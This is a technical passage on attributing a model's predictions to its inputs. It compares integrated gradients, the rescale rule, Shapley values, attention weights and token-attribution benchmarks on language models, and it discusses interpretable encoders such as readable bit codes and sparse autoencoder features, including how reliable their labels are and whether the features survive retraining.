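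Multipliers combine across stages like derivatives in the chain rule. In the example, the product is 2 · 2/3 · 1 = 4/3, which again gives scores of 8/3 and 4/3.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Setting one input at a time to zero | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Rescale rule | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Exact Shapley values | 5/2 | 3/2 | 4 |

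The Shapley values come from the outputs at the four combinations of input and baseline values. The output is 0 at the baseline, 1 at (2, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 4 at (2, 1), so x₁ gets ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (4 − 0) = 5/2.

Integrated gradients and the rescale rule agree here because both inputs enter through a single weighted sum. In larger networks they can differ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the rescale rule as a one-step approximation of integrated gradients. The approximation was close in most of the paper's tests but poor for networks that multiply computed values together. Language models do this in many places. A small example of such a product is max(0, x₁ − 1) · x₂ at (2, 1), again with a baseline of zero. The output is 1, and integrated gradients give 3/4 and 1/4. The paper's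 version of the rescale rule keeps the ordinary derivative at the multiplication and gives 1 and 1, which add up to 2 instead of 1.

The rescale rule can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. If x₂ is never negative, then

max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂).

At (3, 1), the rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the left-hand version and 2 and −1 for the right-hand one. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the rescale rule's inconsistency a serious defect, since training could arrive at either version by chance. Coefficients on embedding dimensions have a worse form of the same problem.

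Shapley values differ from both methods when one input limits another. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the equal split, and proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, that produces it by handling positive and negative contributions separately. They tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences where one class required both of two patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes missed one of them. Using RevealCancel in the network's later layer corrected this.

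### Chains that include trees

A decision tree's prediction is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. Integrated gradients therefore add up to zero however much the prediction changes. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends the method to functions with jumps, and *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that the extension divides each jump among the inputs with a Shapley formula. The extension requires the boundaries where jumps occur to be perpendicular to the input axes. A tree's thresholds meet this requirement in the tree's own inputs, but an encoder in front of the tree usually turns them into slanted or curved boundaries in the raw inputs.

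Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, instead apply the rescale rule to whole models. Let the pipeline consist of the stages h₁, …, hₖ, and let fᵢ(x) be the output after the first i stages. Their generalized rescale rule is

ψₖ = φ(hₖ)
ψᵢ = φ(hᵢ) · [ψᵢ₊₁ ⊘ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′))], for i = k − 1, …, 1.

Here ψᵢ contains the scores for the inputs of stage i, so ψ₁ scores the raw inputs. The table φ(hᵢ) records how much each input of stage i contributed to the change in each of its outputs. The symbol ⊘ means entrywise division, with a result of 0 wherever the denominator is 0. The rule divides each output's score from the stage above by the change in that output, then passes the result to the inputs in proportion to their contributions.

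Each stage can use the method that suits it: TreeSHAP with a single baseline for trees, the ordinary rescale rule for neural networks, and the exact formula for linear models. Chen and colleagues prove that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) at every stage. Their full method, DeepSHAP, repeats the calculation with each background example as the baseline and averages the results. They show that this is the correct way to use many baselines for marginal Shapley values, whereas averaging the background data into a single baseline is correct only for linear models.

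If every stage is linear, the rule gives the exact Shapley values. Otherwise it is an approximation, because it divides the credit for a non-linear change in fixed proportions. Suppose an encoder computes h = x₁ + x₂, and a tree returns 1 if h is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so h rises from 0 to 3.

| Threshold | Integrated gradients | Generalized rescale rule | Exact Shapley values |
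|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 and 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

With the lower threshold, x₁ alone is enough to change the prediction and x₂ alone is not, while the higher threshold requires both. The rule gives the same scores in both cases because they depend only on the size of each input's contribution to h.

The errors can be much larger when contributions nearly cancel. Let h = x₁ − x₂, let the input be (1, 0.99), and let the tree return 1 when h is above 0.005. The encoded value rises by only 0.01, so the rule divides by 0.01 and gives scores of 100 and −99. These correctly add up to 1, but the exact Shapley values are 1 and 0. DeepLIFT can use the derivative when a change inside a neural network is very small, but a tree has no useful derivative. One extreme score can also distort an average over many baselines.

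In the income model with a tree head, TreeSHAP would first score all 37 coordinates. The 30 text scores would then be carried back through PCA and the language model to the words, and the six occupation scores would be summed into a single score for occupation. That sum has the weakness described for one-hot columns, because TreeSHAP treats the six coordinates as separate players.

### Tests on neural encoders with tree heads

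In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) first tested this approach with an LSTM, a neural network that processes its inputs in sequence, as the encoder for XGBoost. They simulated 1,000 examples, each with 60 inputs in groups of three, with correlations of 0.99 within each group. The outcome was the sum of one input from each group plus a little noise. For each example, they replaced all the inputs with their means, then restored them one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score. If the scores are good, R² should rise quickly.

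The backward method did slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples and IME, another sampling method for Shapley values, with 4,000. All three produced a steep initial rise. The advantage may come partly from noise in the sampling methods, because the backward method gives the same scores each time for a fixed set of baselines.

In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues tested a pipeline in which a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, fed boosted trees. The pipeline recognised handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy. They replaced the 10% of pixels with each method's most positive scores, which should lower the prediction, and separately the 10% with the most negative scores, which should raise it. DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. It was roughly ten times as fast as the other three, which each used 100,000 samples per explanation.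 *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, the published version, repeated the comparison 20 times, with five random images each time.

A third test simulated a bank that used a fraud score and a credit score, each from a separate model, as inputs to its own boosted trees. If the bank explains only its own model, it can tell an applicant only that the two scores mattered. With the backward rule, the bank can send each score's attribution to the company that produced the score, and that company can divide the attribution among its own inputs without revealing its model. In the test, this showed that the credit score depended heavily on how recently the applicant had missed payments. This requires the companies to agree on a common set of baselines.

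These results are good evidence that the rule ranks inputs usefully with little computation. They are weaker evidence that individual scores are accurate in size, since an ablation test mainly checks the ranking. The published version recommends the method for debugging and for finding patterns worth investigating. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests exact methods or models that people can interpret directly.

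### From an embedding to a word or category

For an occupation or a word, the backward pass ends at the embedding. If e is the embedding of the actual word and e′ is the baseline vector, integrated gradients give the word the score

Σ_d (e_d − e′_d) · (average derivative along dimension d).

This sum does not depend on the embedding's axes, although the score on a single dimension does. In the earlier example with two categories, A had the embedding (1, 0) and the head had weights of (2, 0). With a baseline of zero, the two dimensions contribute 2 and 0. After the 45-degree rotation they contribute 1 and 1, so the total is still 2. The length of the vector of scores, another possible summary, would fall from 2 to 1.41. Rescaling a dimension also leaves the sum unchanged, because the derivative changes by the inverse factor.

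With a zero baseline, the sum of the attributions over a word's embedding dimensions is exactly the attribution of the word's one-hot column. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) treats the embedding table as a matrix multiplication, as Guo and Berkhahn did for categories, so that the gradient can continue to the word's position in the vocabulary.

Adding up the scores of an input's coordinates is safe with integrated gradients because the method moves all the coordinates together along one line, although it was wrong for Shapley values on one-hot columns. A linear encoder that splits an input into several coordinates does not change that line, but a non-linear encoder can. For example, integrated gradients for x₁² · x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, give x₁ a score of 2/3 and x₂ a score of 1/3. If the integration starts instead from u = x₁², computed at an earlier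 stage, u and x₂ each score 1/2. The Shapley values are 1/2 each in both versions. Analysts therefore need to state at which stage the integration starts, and for text this should be the first embedding layer.

A language model may split a word into several tokens, the pieces of text it processes. Adding up the tokens' scores gives a score for the word and leaves the total unchanged. Some researchers prefer averages for longer units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores between all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This keeps long sentences from ranking highly just because they have more tokens, but the averages no longer add up to the change in the output.

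Word scores like these can expose a model's mistakes. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicted what type of answer a question called for. As expected, the network treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer. But it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, presumably because of a coincidence in the training data.

### Choosing the baseline

The scores in the worked example depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output there is still 0, but x₁ now rises only from 1 to 2, and the integrated gradients become 2 and 2. A neutral prediction at the baseline is therefore not enough to determine the scores.

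For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. But no word corresponds to the zero vector or to the points on the line between it and a real word's embedding. The derivatives along that line may therefore describe the model's behaviour on inputs it never encountered in training, as with the impossible examples that shuffling creates.

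Baselines built from real data avoid part of this problem. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence. An analyst of the income model could use the embeddings of other people's occupations as baselines and average the resulting attributions, which compares a welder with the actual workforce instead of a vector of zeros. This is harder for job descriptions, because they differ in length and the tenth word of one has no natural counterpart in another.

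A single baseline can also hide important inputs, because any coordinate that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero. In Chen and colleagues' test on photographs, black pixels received very small scores with an all-black baseline, even when the object was black. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, the dark parts of the object received substantial scores.

The choice of comparison group also changes what the scores mean. Chen and colleagues explained a mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex had large scores. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity became much more important. The second comparison is more useful to a doctor advising him.

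### How attention mixes words

In a language model, only the first embedding at a word's position stands for that word alone. The output of an attention layer at position i includes the sum

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · vⱼ,

where vⱼ carries information from position j and the attention weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. After one layer, the vector at the position of "manager" in "assistant manager" may contain 0.6 of one word's v and 0.4 of the other's. After several layers, every position can contain information from all the words that the model allows it to use.

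If the backward pass stops at a later layer, it scores positions rather than words. In the extreme case, a model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so at the final layer that position receives all the attribution, even if the prediction depends on a name at the start of the text. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that an earlier word can influence the prediction only through the layers in between. The backward pass therefore has to continue to the first embeddings. It also has to account for each word's effect on both the vectors v and the weights α.

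### Attention weights as importance scores

Attention weights, an intrinsic measure, are easy to misread. A large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, and because the weights are positive, they cannot show that a word lowered the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that information also reaches the output by routes other than attention.

Lai and colleagues summarise a 2019 debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and concluded that attention is not explanation. Serrano and Smith found attention an unreliable guide to what a model's output depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation.

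Lai and colleagues then compared built-in scores with LIME and SHAP on restaurant reviews, film reviews and the detection of fake hotel reviews. The built-in scores were coefficients for a linear classifier, average split gain for XGBoost, and attention weights for an LSTM and for BERT. They measured how many of the top words two methods had in common. The linear classifier and XGBoost shared more top words with each other than either did with the neural networks. Different models tended to share more top words under LIME and SHAP than under the built-in scores. For a single model, however, LIME and SHAP did not consistently share more top words with each other than with the built-in score. For one restaurant review, the top ten words by XGBoost's gain included "is", "can" and "at", and the top ten by BERT's attention included a full stop.

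Agreement alone cannot show which method is right. The BERT scores came from the final attention layer, where each vector already combined information from many words, so some of the disagreement may come from scoring positions rather than words.

### Tests of token attribution in 2026

Tests on current language models usually remove tokens and measure the change in the output, typically the probability of one particular next word or the logarithm of that probability. Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens from the input to Llama-3.1-8B by replacing their embeddings with zeros. In one test they removed the tokens with the highest scores, which should make the correct next word less likely. In a second test they kept only those tokens, which should preserve its probability. The table shows the second result minus the first, combined over different numbers of removed or kept tokens, so higher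 is better.

| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient alone | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, average over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Gradient times input was hardly better than random on two of the three tasks. Averaging the gradient along a line did considerably better, and average attention weights did slightly better than that. This is surprising after the debate of 2019, and it suggests attention weights can be a useful ranking even though they are not contributions. The best method, Jantsch and colleagues' own, carries the vector for the target word backwards through a linear approximation of every layer, then multiplies it by each token's embedding and sums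 over the dimensions.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in another common kind of test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method with higher average scores therefore keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a better result (0.132) than integrated gradients, which kept only 18 (0.089). Huang and Chan corrected this by transforming each method's scores so that all methods kept the same expected share of the words.

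After the correction, the methods beat random scores at finding words sufficient for the prediction. Averaged over five datasets, integrated gradients scored 0.504 and 0.458 on the two main models, against 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. Attention and gradient times input did about equally well, and no method was clearly best. The advantage appeared only when the test kept more than half of the words. Either the models need a lot of context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order, and the test could not show which. On the test of how much the output changes when the important words are removed, integrated gradients did no better than random scores on one of the models. However, Huang and Chan used only 16 points for the integral, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

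The two studies disagree about gradient times input, which was among the better methods for finding sufficient words in one and close to random on most tasks in the other. They removed words differently and used different datasets, so neither result is conclusive. New methods are also hard to rank because their inventors usually run the tests. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds second derivatives, ranks its own method first on all five of its additional measures. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models, but with only seven prompts.

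Some remaining errors involve combinations of words. According to *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients pick out explicit slurs in hateful posts but often miss the surrounding words that also matter. Huang and Chan describe a negative film review in which several methods highlighted "positive" in the phrase "very little positive" but could miss the words that reverse its meaning.

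## Encoders and models built so that their own scores can be read

Permutation, Shapley values and backward attribution can explain a pipeline even if its designer paid no attention to explanation. A designer can also choose an encoder whose outputs have names, so that people can interpret a coefficient or split gain on each output. For tables, the encoder can simply keep one coordinate per column. For text, it has to produce new coordinates that people can describe, either as a short code or as a long list of labelled features.

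### One coordinate for each column

Some of the most accurate models for tables are now tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that receive the labelled rows of a new table together with the row to predict and need no further training. Their attention layers mix the columns, so they have no coefficients for them. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses one of these models, TabICLv2, to fit a linear model for each person, and the linear model makes the prediction.

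Their preprocessing numbers the categories, fills gaps with the column's mean, and rescales and transforms each column separately. It never expands a column, so every coefficient belongs to exactly one. The method then works as follows:

1. Split the training rows into five parts. For each part, let TabICLv2 predict the class probabilities from the labelled rows of the other four, and store its internal vector for each row.
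2. Fit one linear model to these predicted probabilities over the whole table, with lasso and ridge penalties combined.
3. For a new person, find the 400 training rows with the most similar internal vectors.
4. Fit another linear model to the errors that the shared model makes on those rows, giving more weight to the most similar ones.
5. Add the two sets of coefficients.

With shared coefficients P and local corrections D, the score for a class is

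b + Σⱼ (Pⱼ + Dⱼ) · zⱼ,

and column j contributes (Pⱼ + Dⱼ) · (zⱼ − mean of zⱼ). Suppose the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and age has a shared coefficient of 0.06 and a local correction of −0.04. If a person's transformed age is 1.5 above the mean, age contributes 0.02 · 1.5 = 0.03.

Over 386 evaluations on tables with at most 1,600 training rows, the method was on average only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat the boosting library CatBoost in 266 of them. On ten of the datasets, the local corrections raised accuracy from 76.1% with the shared model alone to 89.9%, so the more accurate predictions come with coefficients that are valid for only one person.

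Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the coefficients identify the relevant variables in artificial data where those variables differ from row to row. In task 1, for example, the outcome depends on x₁ · x₂ when x₁₁ is negative and on the squares of x₃ to x₆ otherwise. Each method could select as many variables as were relevant, so its F1 score is roughly the share of the relevant variables it found. The table also gives the score expected from choosing at random. MAPLE is an older method that also fits local linear models, and the methods in the last four rows of the table explain TabICLv2 itself.

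| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.040 |
| In-context local linear model | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| MAPLE | 0.408 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.624 |
| LIME | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.556 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.533 | 0.624 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.540 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.581 |

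All four explanation methods applied to the untouched model did better than the readable model on every task, though only slightly on task 1. A likely reason is that a straight line fits a squared term poorly. If the 400 neighbours include values of x₃ on both sides of zero, the best line through x₃² is nearly flat, and x₃ gets a coefficient close to zero even though it matters.

Eisenberg and colleagues treat the four explainers as a reference rather than as competitors, because the explainers' scores do not determine any prediction. The difference matters to an auditor, who can get an exact explanation of the linear score in about 27 milliseconds per person. LIME took 15 seconds and KernelSHAP 54 seconds to explain the same model. But on this evidence, a biologist looking for the relevant genes would do better to apply an explainer to the unmodified TabICLv2.

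The exact contributions also cover only the last step, not how a column affected the choice of neighbours or the coefficients fitted to them. Two people who differ only in occupation may both have a coefficient of zero for occupation and still get different predictions, because the method compared them with different rows. The method also numbers the occupations and gives the column a single coefficient, as if the occupations had an order. Eisenberg and colleagues did not test the method on text.

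### A short code of readable bits

Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, compress an existing text embedding into 16 bits, about six of which are 1 for a typical document. A small neural network turns the embedding into 16 probabilities. During training, the method draws each bit at random with its probability, and a linear decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from the bits. The network and the decoder together minimise

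reconstruction error + λ · activity + balance + 0.05 · overlap + 0.1 · indecision.

The activity term keeps the number of active bits per document close to six, and the balance term makes all bits about equally common. The other two terms discourage correlated bits and probabilities far from 0 or 1. Without the balance term, all three training runs ended with six bits that were always 1 and ten that were always 0. After training, the bits are no longer random, and each bit is 1 if its probability exceeds one half.

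Training uses no labels, so the bits have no names at first. Iacus and Qi describe them by comparing documents. In one collection, they compared two groups of news items that matched on 15 bits and differed only in bit 8. Nearly all the items in both groups were about sport. "Touchdown" or "quarterback" appeared in 46% of the items with the bit on and 2% of those with it off, while "home run" or "inning" appeared in 1% of the items with the bit on and 24% of those with it off. Among these items, bit 8 mostly separates American football from baseball and other sports.

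Such descriptions can hold for new texts as long as the encoder stays the same. In one collection, a bit divided tweets about airlines into groups that were 71% and 39% negative. Among tweets that the encoder had not seen in training, the shares were 68% and 40%. Every new encoder needs new descriptions, however, because retraining changes the bits. When Iacus and Qi trained the encoder with three random seeds and paired up the bits as well as possible, the pairs averaged only 0.16 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent).

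The code also loses information. A classifier using the 16 bits identified the topics of news items with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the full embedding. The bits reconstruct 16% of the embedding's variance, whereas 16 principal components would reconstruct 24.5%.

Iacus and Qi then fitted regression trees on the bits to predict how many retweets and favourites 5,802 tweets about five news events received. Each bit allows only one split, so none has an advantage in the number of split points, and each is on in 39% to 47% of the tweets. For retweets, bit 11 had the largest share of the tree's split gain and the highest permutation importance in a random forest. For favourites, bit 6 ranked first by split gain, but bit 2 ranked first by permutation importance.

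Bit 2 has a fairly clear interpretation in part of the data. Iacus and Qi examined 1,476 tweets about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, all with bits 5 and 11 on:

| Word in the tweet | Bit 2 off | Bit 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| "jesuischarlie" | 10.7% | 29.5% |
| "cartoons" | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| "attack" | 35.1% | 11.4% |
| "police" | 16.1% | 0.4% |

Here bit 2 separates solidarity and opinion from reports of the incident. It was on in 62% of the tweets with the most favourites and 17% of those with the fewest. Its permutation score therefore describes the importance of a distinction that a person can understand, unlike a score for dimension 412 of the original embedding.

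The description is still approximate. One popular tweet described a tribute with pencils and silence, but its bit 2 was off. The meaning of a bit can also depend on the other bits, and Iacus and Qi do not claim a fixed meaning for any of them. Bit 6, which ranks first by split gain, is on for tweets about all five events and has no short name. A bit's score may also have little to do with content. In the retweet tree, tweets in the branch with bits 13 and 11 both on had few retweets, but 91% of them were about the Germanwings crash, for which the dataset included tweets with as few as 25 retweets, compared with a minimum of 100 for the other events.

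### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder makes the vector longer instead of shorter. It turns a vector x from inside a language model into a list a of many more numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec.

In the basic version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|aₖ|. The penalty on the activations tends to make each feature represent one recognisable thing, such as dogs or misspellings. It also makes the loss depend on the choice of axes.

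Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use sparse autoencoders to represent whole documents. They run a document through the language model Llama 3.3 70B, compute 65,536 features at each token, and keep each feature's largest activation in the document. To label a feature, another language model reads ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and writes a description such as "mentions of dogs". *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) instead trains autoencoders on a search model's finished text embeddings.

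When the autoencoder works on the same vector as the head, an analyst can even keep the existing head. Let dₖ be column k of W_dec and e = x − x̂ the part of x that the autoencoder misses. A linear head with weights w then computes

wᵀx = wᵀb_dec + Σₖ aₖ · (wᵀdₖ) + wᵀe.

Feature k has the coefficient wᵀdₖ, which does not depend on the axes of x. However, the term wᵀe has no label and can be large if the reconstruction is poor.

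Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, train a new head on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish text written by AI from text written by people. They label features from four layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, then test each label by having a language model predict, from the label alone, how strongly the feature responds to each of 50 documents. The label's fidelity score is the correlation between the predicted and true ranks. Features whose labels score above 0.7 go into a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and the explanation of a prediction lists the features that contributed most, with their labels.

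The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on texts from the same source as the training data and on two collections of other texts. The "adapted" autoencoders had extra training on texts from the task.

| Classifier | Same source | Other texts (COLING) | Other texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural detector, fine-tuned | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Hand-made linguistic features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
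| Standard autoencoders, all features | 91.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |
| Standard autoencoders, fidelity above 0.7 | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Adapted autoencoders, all features | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Adapted autoencoders, fidelity above 0.7 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Autoencoders of the fine-tuned detector, fidelity above 0.7 | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The readable detector with adapted autoencoders scores seven points below the neural detector on familiar texts and 17 points above it on the COLING texts. Requiring good labels barely lowers the adapted version's score, but it lowers the standard version's score on COLING by eight points.

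The better results on other texts may not be due to the autoencoder features. Autoencoders built on the fine-tuned detector scored as badly on COLING as the detector did, so fine-tuning seems to have caused the poor scores. A plain linear classifier on the unmodified language model might have done as well, but the main comparison does not include one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a similar case in which the apparent advantage of autoencoder features shrank once the ordinary vectors were summarized over tokens just as carefully.

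As in any regression, correlated inputs and suppressors can also make the coefficients of a readable head misleading. These problems are likely to be common when the head has thousands of overlapping features.

### How accurate the labels are

Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was third-person singular verbs, but which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another was labeled as web development instructions but responds to code in the programming language Dart. Texts written to match these labels activated neither feature. If a head gave the "verbs" feature a large coefficient, a reader would wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on verb form.

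Errors of this kind are hard to count because nobody knows the correct label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models usually both write and grade the labels, so shared mistakes can go unnoticed. People typically check about a hundred features by hand, out of 16,384 to 262,144. The paper distinguishes labels that miss a pattern in the spelling or context from faults in the features themselves, such as a feature that responds to unrelated texts or two features that divide one concept arbitrarily. Each half of a divided concept can look clear alone. But if one feature responds to some mathematical terms and the other to the rest, the coefficient on either understates the importance of mathematics, and a reader who sees only one label won't notice.

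Jiang and colleagues ran one of the few tests of feature labels in which the right answer was known. They compared sets of film descriptions from different genres, and sets of answers in different tones, then checked whether the labels of the features that differed most matched the known difference. They scored a match as 1 and a related label as 0.5, and the top five labels averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Labels are therefore good enough to suggest how two collections differ, though Jiang and colleagues relabelled the most important features before later analyses.

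A label can also have a high fidelity score, meaning that it accurately predicts when a feature responds, without revealing anything the language model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, features from language models with random weights had overall interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. They recommend testing labels on texts chosen to be misleading and checking that each label fits its own feature better than it fits similar features. Dugan and colleagues' filter tests labels on documents from across the activation range, which is more thorough than using a few selected examples but less thorough than what Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend.

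### Whether the features survive retraining

Even a correct label is of limited use if the feature doesn't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with only the random seed changed. Just 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

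Later results vary widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a much smaller model. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at a sparsity level of 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. The sparsity level, which analysts might choose for other reasons, can therefore determine whether the features are reproducible.

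The stable features are also the more useful ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable features damaged the language model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Stable features also had better labels, which were more often about phrases and meanings, whereas 39% of the labels of unstable features mentioned a substring. The unstable features of different runs occupy much the same subspace, but the axes within it differ from run to run, so the problem of arbitrary axes remains on a smaller scale.

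An analyst can therefore train several autoencoders and use only the features that recur. This takes more computation, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that statistics from a single run predict stability fairly well, with an AUC of 0.869.

### Reading an embedding through a vocabulary

Embeddings taken from a language model can be interpreted with less computation and without an autoencoder. To score the possible next tokens, the model multiplies its final vector h by an unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. An analyst can apply the same matrix to a text embedding and list the tokens with the highest scores in U · h, and this list does not depend on the embedding's axes.

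The lists are often disappointing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found that the top tokens for three language models were mostly frequent words with little meaning, whatever the text was about. They traced these words to the directions in which U stretches vectors the most and the least. Their filter keeps only the directions in between:

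h′ = V_mid · V_midᵀ · h,

where the columns of V_mid are the middle singular vectors of U. It needs no training, shortens the embeddings and improved results on a standard collection of embedding tasks by up to 14.1%. That is good evidence for the filtered embeddings, but it does not measure how well the listed words describe a text. The listed tokens also need not occur in the text, so their scores are not attributions to its words.

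### From a named property back to the words

Suppose the income model had a linear head on labelled features, and the feature "seniority" had a coefficient of $12,000. If the label is right, the coefficient would describe seniority and not the words that signalled it, as would the weight on a seniority coordinate. An autoencoder records the token at which a feature is most active, but attention brings in information from other tokens, so that token may not be what activated the feature. If the feature is most active at "nine" in "responsible for a team of nine", the number alone probably did not activate it.

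Finding the words requires the methods that start from the raw input, and here the two approaches work well together. When an analyst deletes a word and runs the pipeline again, the prediction of a linear head changes by exactly

Σₖ cₖ · Δaₖ,

where cₖ is the coefficient of feature k and Δaₖ the change in its activation. Deleting "senior" might lower the seniority feature by 0.5 and raise an "entry-level" feature, with a coefficient of −$5,000, by 0.1. Predicted income then falls by $6,000 through the first and $500 through the second. A deletion score alone would give only the total of $6,500. The labels suggest why the word matters, and the total remains correct even if both labels are wrong.

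An analyst who leaves the model unchanged gets that total without training an autoencoder, checking thousands of labels or replacing the head. The tests with TabICLv2 suggest that this is usually the better choice for a table whose columns already have names. Labelled features are more useful for long texts, where a list of several hundred word scores may be accurate but hard to use. For example, a student whose essay a detector has flagged can do little with the information that "the" and "moreover" counted against it, but can dispute a named habit of style whose label has passed a test.
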